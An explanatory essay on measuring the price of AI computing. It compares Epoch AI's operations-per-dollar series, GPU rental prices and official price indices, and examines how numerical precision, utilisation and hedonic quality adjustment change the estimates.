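# Measuring the Cost of Computing for AI: Operations per Dollar, Price Indices, Memory and Rental Prices

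## What a computing price is supposed to measure

The price of computing is what a buyer pays for a given amount of machine arithmetic. Forecasters of AI progress use it to estimate how much computing power a budget will buy. There are several such prices, and they have recently moved in different directions. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold in 2025 delivered about 90% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024. But the official US price index for computers, published in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026), rose about 5% in the year to early 2026. The rent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

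These figures could all be correct, because they measure different things. Epoch AI measures the price per unit of arithmetic for a changing mix of new AI chips, the official index covers computers and peripheral equipment in general, and the H100 rental price tracks one ageing chip during a shortage. Forecasters go wrong when they treat one of them as "the" price of compute.

### What AI developers buy, and what for

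An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many multiplications and additions at once. Leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The circuits that do the arithmetic share a package with stacks of fast memory, which is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). To train a large model, developers need these chips built into servers with ordinary processors and storage. Switches and cables connect the servers, which also need a building, cooling, a substation and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, so even an accurate series of server prices would leave out the other 40%.

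Many AI developers rent computing hardware instead of buying it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. An hourly rent normally has to cover the chip, everything around it, and the owner's profit. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of companies that own huge numbers of chips, so much of their computing may involve no market transaction to observe.

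Developers use computing for three kinds of work. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on its data. Experiments are smaller runs that researchers use to find out what to train and how. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model for users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, and that most of the research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Forecasters most often track the final training run of a famous model, which is probably a minority of the computing a lab pays for.

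### The hardware terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of them a chip can do per second. Manufacturers quote a peak, which assumes every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. A chip's price-performance is this peak divided by its purchase price.

A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits (FP32) to 8 or 4 (FP8, FP4), and each halving roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. A chip's peak speed can therefore double because its buyer accepts less precise numbers. This counts as cheaper computing only if the resulting models are just as good.

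Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second move between a chip and its attached memory. Interconnect is the links and switches that carry data between chips. The *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) from Hot Chips, a chip-industry conference, separates the fast links inside a group of chips, such as Nvidia's NVLink, from the wider network, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, that joins every chip in a cluster. Arithmetic units stall whenever data arrive late from memory or from other chips.

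Utilisation is the share of peak operations that a real workload achieves. For language models, it is usually calculated as the number of tokens (fragments of text) processed per second, multiplied by the operations the model needs per token and divided by the peak operations per second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) approximates the operations per token in training as six times the number of parameters active for that token. It reports 21% utilisation on Nvidia B300 chips, against a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. At 21% utilisation, a model with 100 billion active parameters would process roughly 790 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 3,750 at peak.

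This ratio depends on whether repeated work is counted. Some training set-ups save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, and the Beam figure leaves this recomputation out. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a model trained on 256 GB200 chips whose reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33% when recomputation was included, within one percentage point of the figure from the hardware's own counters. Beam's 21% is therefore best compared with the 26%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that a chip waiting for data transfers can also register as busy while its utilisation, in the sense used here, drops.

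### From dollars to operations

These pieces fit together in an accounting identity:

$$\text{operations performed} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\text{price per peak operation}} \times \text{utilisation}$$

It holds by definition. All the disagreement is about what to put into it.

An imaginary chip with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s rents for $3.60 an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the rent buys $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ peak operations, or $10^{18}$ per dollar. A budget of $100 million then buys $10^{26}$ peak operations, and at 30% utilisation the chips perform $3 \times 10^{25}$. The table varies the inputs while holding the budget fixed. The last column shows the result if better methods have meanwhile doubled what each operation achieves.

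| Case | Price per $10^{18}$ peak operations | Utilisation | Operations performed | With methods twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 | 30% | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| New chip at half the price per peak operation | $0.50 | 30% | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | $12 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Same new chip, harder to keep busy | $0.50 | 20% | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{25}$ |
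| Old chip, rent up by a fifth | $1.20 | 30% | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |

In the third row, the price per peak operation halves, but the buyer gets only a third more work done. Memory and interconnect enter the identity through utilisation, so a forecaster who holds utilisation constant is assuming that they keep pace with arithmetic. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI computing systems, measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so combining its utilisation figures with a price per 8-bit peak operation overstates the operations performed by about a factor of two.

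A purchase price has to be spread over the chip's working life, because a buyer pays once and computes for years. If the imaginary chip costs $30,000 and runs without pause for four years, it offers about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ peak operations, at 24 cents per $10^{18}$. The $1.00 rental price is higher because it also has to cover the server, the building, power, financing, idle hours and the owner's profit. Economists call the owner's cost of using the chip for one period the user cost, which consists of the return required on the money tied up, plus wear and loss of resale value.

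User cost is sensitive to how long the machine stays worth running. In its model of a one-gigawatt data center, Epoch AI counts 24% of the up-front cost of servers and networking, and 13% of the cost of the building, as an annual cost, which brings the yearly total to about $8.5 billion. With chips of the same speed and purchase price, the total would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

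The identity also works for growth rates, so it can be used to check published numbers quickly. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200%. Spending therefore multiplied by about 2.4 each year and capacity by about 3, so the price per unit of capacity must have fallen by about 20% a year. This figure is rough because both growth rates are given only as "over" some number.

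### Algorithmic efficiency as a separate multiplier

Model capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as the number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained from a given amount of computing, and it rises when researchers find better model designs, data or training methods. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two successive conversions. Hardware price-performance turns dollars into operations, $b = f_h(i)$, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into model performance, $p = f_a(b)$.

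Forecasters often simplify the second conversion to a single number. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capability is driven by effective compute, which is $A \times T$, algorithmic efficiency times training compute. This simplification assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, which is false for methods that help large runs more than small ones.

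Both conversions contributed to the fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. That cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware price-performance roughly every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4 over that period, and a halving of the operations needed every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, these give 160, which is close to the observed fall given how imprecise the inputs are. Most of the fall came from better methods, which reduced the number of operations needed.

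The recent picture looks similar. Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) puts growth in quality-adjusted US AI production at over 2,000% a year, or at least 21-fold. Raw capacity tripled, so quality adjustment accounts for the remaining factor of around seven. Korinek and McKelvey name algorithmic progress as the largest contributor.

Keeping the multiplier separate prevents double counting. Software that keeps chips busier raises utilisation, and a training method that reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations raises algorithmic efficiency. Both lower the price of a finished AI answer, as do cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so that price cannot be used in the identity as a price of operations.

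### Price indices and deflators

A price index tracks the price of a defined good or bundle over time, relative to a base date. If the index is 100 in the base year and 80 two years later, the price has fallen by 20%.

A deflator is a price index used to turn spending into an estimate of the quantity bought. US business investment in computers rose 73.3% in current dollars in the year to the first quarter of 2026 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Private fixed investment*, 2026). It rose 65.4% after deflation (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Real gross private domestic investment*, 2026), because the price index rose by roughly 5%. If all this equipment had been AI chips, and their performance per dollar had improved by 45% over the year, which is Epoch AI's trend before adjusting for inflation, the same spending would mean a rise in quantity of about 150%. That assumption is unrealistic,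 but it gives an idea of how much the estimate depends on the deflator. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adds that a deflator has to do more than track the cheapest good product, because it must cover the whole range of quality on sale and include the uncertainty in how its maker measured quality.

Whoever builds an index has to settle on a unit, a buyer, a set of weights and a date.

The unit being priced might be an hour of one particular chip, as in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, or a peak operation. Epoch AI multiplies peak operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision gets the same score, whereas a plain count of operations would double. Units tied more closely to a particular job can change at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6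 times in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

The choice of buyer matters because buyers face different prices for similar hardware. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay, including Nvidia's profit margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This suits an index of owners' costs, but it understates the cost of Google's chips to anyone who has to rent them.

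An average depends on how much weight each product gets. Epoch AI's spending-weighted average of performance per dollar was about 2.3 times the H100's in the last quarter of 2025. A plain average over the same six groups of chips would be about 3.0 times, because it would give more weight to Google's and Amazon's own chips, which offered the most performance per dollar but received a small share of the spending.

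A forecaster's trend depends heavily on the dates it covers. Epoch AI's series rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

### Three tests for a good measure

Different users need a computing price for different jobs, so it helps to fix in advance what would count as success.

Dividing spending by a computing price, and allowing for utilisation, should give the amount of useful computing the money bought. This can sometimes be checked against outside evidence. For example, OpenAI has reported that its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI translates into a 17-fold rise in computing power. A good price series, applied to OpenAI's spending over those years, should imply a rise of about that size.

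The measure should also reflect what AI developers actually pay under the terms they get. For a lab that rents chips under long contracts, a chip's launch price is at best an indirect guide to what the lab pays.

The last test is whether knowing the price improves a forecast of later capability, for instance on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. This test is the hardest to run because spending has grown so fast that it can obscure the effect of prices. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Data on the computing used to train individual models have also been scarce since 2024, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes.

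A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Developers really do pay the H100's rental price, but it is a poor guide to how much computing they buy once they move to newer chips that do more in an hour. Peak operations per dollar can track the capacity of new hardware well while missing a rise in rents altogether. The price of AI output at a fixed level of capability might forecast progress better than either, but it combines the effects of hardware, methods and profit margins, so it cannot be used to estimate how many operations anyone bought. No published study appears to have applied all three tests to all the candidates, so some of the comparison has to rely on calculations from other people's figures.

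## The case for operations per dollar

Researchers measure the size of a training run in operations, so a forecaster with a price per operation can convert a budget directly into the size of a training run, correcting only for utilisation. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict how a model's error falls with more training, also take operations as their input. The trend that forecasters extrapolate most often, the growth in training compute for frontier language models, is measured in operations too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that growth at about fivefold a year since 2020.

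The same dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. If operations grow fivefold while costs grow 3.5-fold, each dollar must buy about 43% more operations every year, which is close to what most studies of the chips themselves find. This check is weaker than it looks, because analysts estimate training costs partly from hardware prices. Still, it suggests that operations per dollar is suitable for forecasters' purposes, at least over several years.

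Operations per dollar also has a long record, and anyone can rebuild or challenge a series because manufacturers publish the peak speeds of their chips. A 32-bit multiplication is the same operation today as it was in 2006, so nobody has to judge how much better a new computer is, which hedonic regression requires.

### The older estimates

Economists and forecasters were estimating the price of computing long before anyone trained a large language model. Nordhaus (2001) found that instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.6 years. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, put the improvement in ordinary processors at tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Early estimates for GPUs varied widely with the number format. Bergal (2019) found a doubling time of 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3.0 years at 16 bits, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and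 add in one step. The 1.8-year estimate rested on only nine data points.

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 chips in the sample that researchers had used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each month. The overall figure was close to the 2.5 years that Cotra had assumed in the 2020 "biological anchors" forecast of when transformative AI might arrive.

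These figures are out of date because the data stop before the H100. They also count only 32-bit operations, which are a poor guide to modern AI chips. Since 2017, Nvidia's data center chips have had tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, usually at 16 bits or fewer. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that 16-bit tensor arithmetic is on average about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and about 15 times as fast on an H100. It warned that 32-bit price-performance is therefore biased against AI chips.

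In its 2022 study, Epoch AI suspected that machine-learning chips seemed to improve faster partly because labs were moving to better chips, which would be a change in what people buy rather than in what the industry can make. It therefore recommended the slower 2.5-year figure. Its current series instead counts what people buy.

### What the average dollar buys

Epoch AI's 2026 series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter $Q$ from 2023 to 2025 it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total paid for them:

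$$V_Q = \frac{\sum_c n_{c,Q}\, s_c\, b_c}{\sum_c n_{c,Q}\, p_c}$$

Here $n_{c,Q}$ is the number of chips of type $c$ sold in the quarter, $s_c$ is the chip's peak operations per second, $b_c$ is the number of bits in each operand, and $p_c$ is the price. The unit is therefore the bit-operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not raise the result. A chip that sells few units has little effect on the result, even if it is excellent.

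By this measure, a dollar bought about $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth from the first quarter to the last was slower, at about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series was nearly flat until a spurt began in mid-2024.

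Individual chips got cheaper only slowly. The H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter over the three years, partly because Nvidia cut its price and partly because of general inflation. Most of the growth in average performance per dollar came from buyers moving to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 20% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. At 2025 prices, a GB200 offers about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and a GB300 about 2.3 times. As the move neared completion, growth slowed to about 2.5% in the final quarter, and it probably won't speed up again until buyers move to another generation.

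Some of the shift came from US export policy rather than technology. The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules on China, offers about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for over 10% of spending in early 2025, then disappeared from the series after a US ban. Without it, the early-2025 average would have been about 9% higher.

### The choices behind the number

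The operations-per-dollar figure is a sales-weighted average based on peak speed and the owner's purchase price for the bare chip, in constant dollars. Each of these choices could have been made differently.

**Peak or achieved speed.** Epoch AI uses the speeds on specification sheets, which exist for every chip. Benchmarks of real workloads would be more relevant, but no single benchmark covers chips from 2006 to 2025. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that achieved speed in AI training was 20–70% of peak. If that percentage stayed constant over time, the trend would be unaffected. But if it fell from 40% to 30% over three years because new chips are harder to use fully, 49% annual growth in peak performance would mean only about 35% annual growth in operations performed.

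Tensor cores add a further complication, because Nvidia's recent ones run twice as fast on data in which at least two of every four numbers are zero. Few training runs meet that condition, and counting the bonus anyway raises measured growth, from 41% to 50% a year at 16 bits in the dataset that Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) assembled for *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

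Google's TPU v6e offers $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times the industry average at the end of 2025. The average seems the better input for forecasting total computing capacity because it shows how much computing the industry got for its money, while the best chip shows what is technically possible. A single lab deciding what to buy next needs neither figure, since it can compare the particular chips and prices available to it.

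Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses launch prices, which are easy to find but miss later discounts. Epoch AI tries to estimate what buyers actually paid, though the evidence is thin. For the H100 it uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the price at around $24,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company earned $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's accounts suggests a price closer to $30,000. Epoch AI also fixed an error that had made its assumed prices too high. The lower prices implied more H100 and H200 sales than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised them slightly.

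Epoch AI estimates that Google pays its manufacturing partner about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, and that Amazon's Trainium2 costs about $4,000. The v6e is about 7% slower than an H100 at 16 bits, but it delivers 5.9 times as many operations per dollar because the H100 costs $26,000. The H100 figure is Nvidia's selling price, while the v6e figure is Google's procurement cost.

Much of that gap is Nvidia's profit. A B200, the standalone version of the GB200's processor, costs an estimated $6,400 to make. At that price it would deliver more operations per dollar than the v6e does at $4,100. If Google resold the v6e at a 75% gross margin, about what Nvidia earns on its GPUs, the chip would cost $16,400 and score about 1.5, below the GB200.

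The low price applies to Google DeepMind because its parent company pays it, but an outside lab can't get that price. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives an on-demand rent of $2.70 an hour for a v6e. At that rate, nine weeks of rent comes to as much as Google pays for the chip outright, although the rent also covers power, networking and the building.

Margins also affect performance per dollar across the whole series. Buyers spent about $196 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's series in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers whose costs it tracks spent roughly $53 billion producing chips that year. The two figures cover slightly different sets of chips, but the gap is large enough that stronger competition could raise performance per dollar a lot without any technical progress.

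Epoch AI counts only the price of the accelerator, but by one estimate a complete eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than its eight GPUs. If that premium were constant, including it would lower operations per dollar without changing their growth rate, but it's not clear that it is constant. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit operations. With list prices of around $35,000 per GPU for H100 servers and SemiAnalysis's upper estimate of $49,000 per GPU for GB200 racks, performance per dollar rises about 1.8-fold, the same as for bare chips. But the largest cloud companies reportedly paid only about $24,000 per GPU for whole H100 servers in 2025, and perhaps $44,000 per GPU for GB200 racks, which makes their gain about 1.35-fold.

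Epoch AI adjusts for consumer-price inflation, which raises the growth in operations per dollar from 45% to 49% a year because it makes earlier chips look more expensive. Our World in Data makes the same adjustment and explains that no price index exists for AI goods, so the consumer index is used to show what else the money could have bought. A forecaster whose budget is in dollars not adjusted for inflation should use the 45% figure.

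Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures for each group of chips, so several of these choices can be tested directly. The table shows how the fitted trend changes under different assumptions. The rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Version of the series | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| As published | 49% |
| GB300 scored at its 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed | 40% |
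| TPU v6e and Trainium2 left out | 40% |
| H100 priced at $24,000 throughout | 40% |
| GB300 at 8 bits, and TPU v6e and Trainium2 left out | 30% |
| All three changes together | 23% |
| Each 4-bit operation on a Blackwell chip counted as a full operation | almost 90% |

The published interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so it doesn't cover any of these changes. Some rows are more believable than others. The 23% looks too pessimistic, because Epoch AI found no other report of H100s selling for $24,000 in 2023, when they were scarce. Leaving out the Google and Amazon chips is right for a buyer who can't get them at cost, but wrong for the industry as a whole. The remaining two changes concern precision, which has caused more argument than any other choice.

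### Huang's law and the precision dispute

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling roughly every 13 months. This claim, known as Huang's law, describes speed, not price. Epoch AI's 2022 study found that the GPUs in its data improved far more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy to Huang's law mixing number formats, from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the measured rate.

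Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips shows how much the number format matters. After inflation, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. This comparison measures performance in bit-operations, using the GB300's 4-bit speed and the P100's 16-bit speed. It can be redone in other units using the speeds in Epoch AI's hardware database and the fact that the GB300's 4-bit rate is six times its 16-bit rate.

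| What counts as performance | P100 | GB300 | Speed ratio | Ratio per dollar | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations, without tensor cores | $9.3 \times 10^{12}$ | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | 9 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 16-bit operations | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 130 | 24 | 40% |
| Bit-operations | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $6 \times 10^{16}$ | 200 | 37 | 47% |
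| Operations at each chip's lowest precision | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 790 | 140 | 70% |

The last row roughly matches Huang's law, since a 790-fold rise in 9.4 years is slightly more than a doubling every year. The first row leaves out tensor cores, where Nvidia put most of its effort, so taking it literally would lead to the absurd conclusion that AI hardware has barely become cheaper since 2016.

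The middle rows are closer together than the dispute might suggest. Fixing the precision at 16 bits takes the gain per dollar from 37 to 24, so about two-thirds of it survives. Multiplying by the number of bits already cancels the ordinary benefit of narrower numbers, because a format with half the bits usually runs twice as fast. The GB300 is an exception. Its 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, and this gives it a bonus of 1.5 in bit-operations. Without the bonus it would actually be a worse buy than the GB200 on this measure, since it does the same number of 8-bit or 16-bit operations per second and costs more. (It also has more memory, for which bit-operations give no credit.)

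Other estimates at fixed precision are similar. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast GPU costs to work out when regenerating AI-made images becomes cheaper than storing them. They fitted trends to Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the cost per unit of 16-bit speed fell 30% a year, which means 43% more operations per dollar each year. When they instead used each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, the cost fell 41% a year, which means 69% more operations per dollar each year. They used the slower rate in their model.

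Even the slower rate depends on which chips are in the sample. Zheng and colleagues give costs of $92 per trillion operations per second for the V100 of 2017 and $16 for the B200 of 2024. A line through those two points falls only about 23% a year. Still, several estimates at 16 bits, including the 41% from Del Sozzo and colleagues, are between 40% and 43%. They share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

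### Is a 4-bit operation worth having?

The objection to counting operations at falling precision is that a less precise operation does less. In the 4-bit format that Nvidia's chips use, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If a model trained with such numbers turns out worse, the count of operations overstates the gain. Scaling laws were also mostly fitted to training runs at higher precision, so a forecaster can't simply plug a count of 4-bit operations into them.

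The objection is much weaker now for 8-bit training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes 8-bit training as widely adopted and uses it as the baseline for judging 4-bit training. A lab that moves from 16 to 8 bits gets up to twice as many operations from the same chip. Epoch AI's series counts bit-operations, so it doesn't record this gain and probably understates progress here. Anyone who combines the 49% with a forecast of training compute in plain operations has to add the change of format separately.

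The evidence for 4-bit training is worth taking seriously but too mixed to justify counting its gains in full. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4 bits and once in 8. For the 4-bit run, the researchers stored numbers in blocks of 16 with a shared scaling factor, spread out extreme values before rounding, and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that errors would cancel out. The 4-bit model's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did a little worse at coding, 56.7% against 59.5%, which the researchers suspect is noise.

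Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several newer recipes on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. Their best recipe finished less than 1.2% behind 16-bit training on the smaller model and less than 0.81% behind on the larger one, but it needed the last 15% of the network to stay at 16 bits. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can mislead. They say there is "still no definitive solution". These models are small by leading labs' standards. Most of the researchers in the two studies work for the company that sells the chips.

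Neither result is a measured saving in time or money, and Nvidia's report does not cover runtime efficiency. On the GB300's specification sheet, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast. If 15% of the work in a 4-bit run stays at 16 bits, the run takes $0.15 + 0.85/6 \approx 0.29$ of the time of a 16-bit run, while an 8-bit run takes half the time. By this rough estimate, the 4-bit run is about 1.7 times as fast as the 8-bit run, compared with three times on the specification sheet.

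The small gap in loss also offsets part of the gain. Suppose loss falls with training compute raised to the power 0.05, about the exponent that early scaling studies found. Closing a 1% gap would then take about 22% more compute, and closing a 1.5% gap about 35% more. This leaves a net gain of a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. If the sensitive layers can run at 8 bits, which Nvidia's recipe allows, the net gain is about 1.7 to 1.9. On a GB200, whose 4-bit arithmetic is only twice as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives between no gain and a factor of 1.4. Time spent waiting for memory or for other chips would reduce all of these figures.

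Measured in bit-operations, the move from 8 to 4 bits is a 1.5-fold gain on the GB300 and no gain on the GB200. This is fairly close to these estimates, and much closer than the threefold and twofold gains given by a plain count of operations. The objection is therefore right about Huang's law and mostly wrong about Epoch AI's series. The GB300's 4-bit speed has some value, but each of its 4-bit operations should count for less than an H100's 8-bit operation.

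Precision can't keep falling, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1, and training already breaks down when every layer uses 4 bits. For forecasts more than a few years ahead, it makes more sense to start from the growth of about 40% a year at fixed precision and add any further change of format as a one-time increase of perhaps 1.3 to 2 times, in the year when labs are likely to adopt it.

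## The case for quality-adjusted price indices

Nvidia's GB300 delivers fewer 8-bit or 16-bit operations per dollar than the GB200, yet customers bought it, presumably for its larger memory or faster 4-bit arithmetic. Economists have dealt with this kind of problem since the days of mainframes by treating a computer as a bundle of characteristics and using market prices to estimate what buyers will pay for each characteristic.

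Estimates of how much chips have improved can vary a lot depending on which specification is used. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. Over ten years, speed would increase 127-fold at the first rate and 63-fold at the second. Neither figure measures how much better the chips became for the people who bought them.

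### What market prices reveal

Feenstra and Knittel (2009), in *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, set out the theory. A machine with characteristics $x$, running software $s$, gives its owner services $f(x,s)$ and costs $h(x)$. A buyer who can choose both the type of machine and how many to buy will look for the lowest price per unit of service, $h(x)/f(x,s)$. At that minimum,

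$$\frac{h_x}{h} = \frac{f_x}{f}$$

where the subscript means the effect of a little more of one characteristic. If an extra 10 gigabytes of memory adds 3% to the price, it must also add about 3% to the machine's usefulness, or the buyer would have picked a different machine. A statistician who sees only prices and specifications can therefore estimate how useful each specification is.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) shows how the Bureau (BLS) adjusts computer prices for quality in the PPI, the official US measure of the prices that producers receive. BLS staff collected 2,022 desktop computer configurations from manufacturers' websites and regressed price on specifications. Each extra gigabyte of memory added $25.77 to the price, and each gigabyte of hard disk added 24 cents. If a manufacturer raises a computer's memory from 2.5 to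 4 gigabytes and keeps the price at $1,000, BLS values the improvement at $38.66 and records a price fall of 3.9%.

Studies using this approach have often produced similar results. The same BLS document cites three studies of mainframes, covering periods between 1951 and 1984, which found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 21% to 27% a year. A later study of personal computers found a fall of 28% a year.

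### Matched models and hedonic regression

An alternative is to ask the manufacturer what an improvement cost, as BLS does for simple goods. If a nail goes from $1.25 to $2.00 and galvanising it accounts for 50 cents of the increase, the pure price increase is 20%. This method fails when a better product costs less to make, as is often the case with chips. Holdway (2001), in *An Alternative Methodology*, cites estimates that the cost of making Intel's Pentium processor fell from $111 to $40 over two shifts to finer manufacturing, while its top speed rose from 66 to 200 megahertz. The cost of the improvement was negative, so it can't be used to measure the improvement's value.

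A matched-model index avoids valuing improvements at all. It compares the price of each product with the price of the same product one period earlier, then averages the ratios. With $n$ models on sale in both periods, a common version is

$$I = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{i,2}}{p_{i,1}}\right)^{1/n}$$

This works well if sellers cut the prices of old products when better ones appear. Intel's 66-megahertz Pentium cost $965 in spring 1993 and $230 in November 1995, when much faster Pentiums were on sale. The 76% fall in its price reflects the arrival of those chips, even though they don't enter the calculation.

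A hedonic index uses regression to compare products that differ. The time-dummy version pools prices from several periods:

$$\ln p_{it} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k \ln x_{ik} + \sum_{t \geq 2} \delta_t D_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the price of chip $i$ in period $t$, $x_{ik}$ is its amount of characteristic $k$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part the regression leaves unexplained. The dummy $D_t$ equals 1 for prices from period $t$ and 0 otherwise. Each $\beta_k$ is the percentage by which price rises when characteristic $k$ rises by 1%. $\delta_t$ is the difference in log price between period $t$ and the first period for a chip with the same characteristics, so the proportional price change is $e^{\delta_t} - 1$. A $\delta_t$ of −0.693 means that prices halved.

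Operations per dollar is a special case of this equation in which the coefficient on speed is fixed at 1 and the coefficients on everything else at 0. A hedonic regression estimates those coefficients from the data, which is an advantage only if the data are good enough.

A hypothetical example shows how the methods can give different results. A company sells two chips in year 1. In year 2 it launches a new generation that is twice as fast at the same prices, and keeps the old chips on its price list.

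| Chip | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, small | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Old, large | 2 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| New, small | 2 | not on sale | $10,000 |
| New, large | 4 | not on sale | $20,000 |

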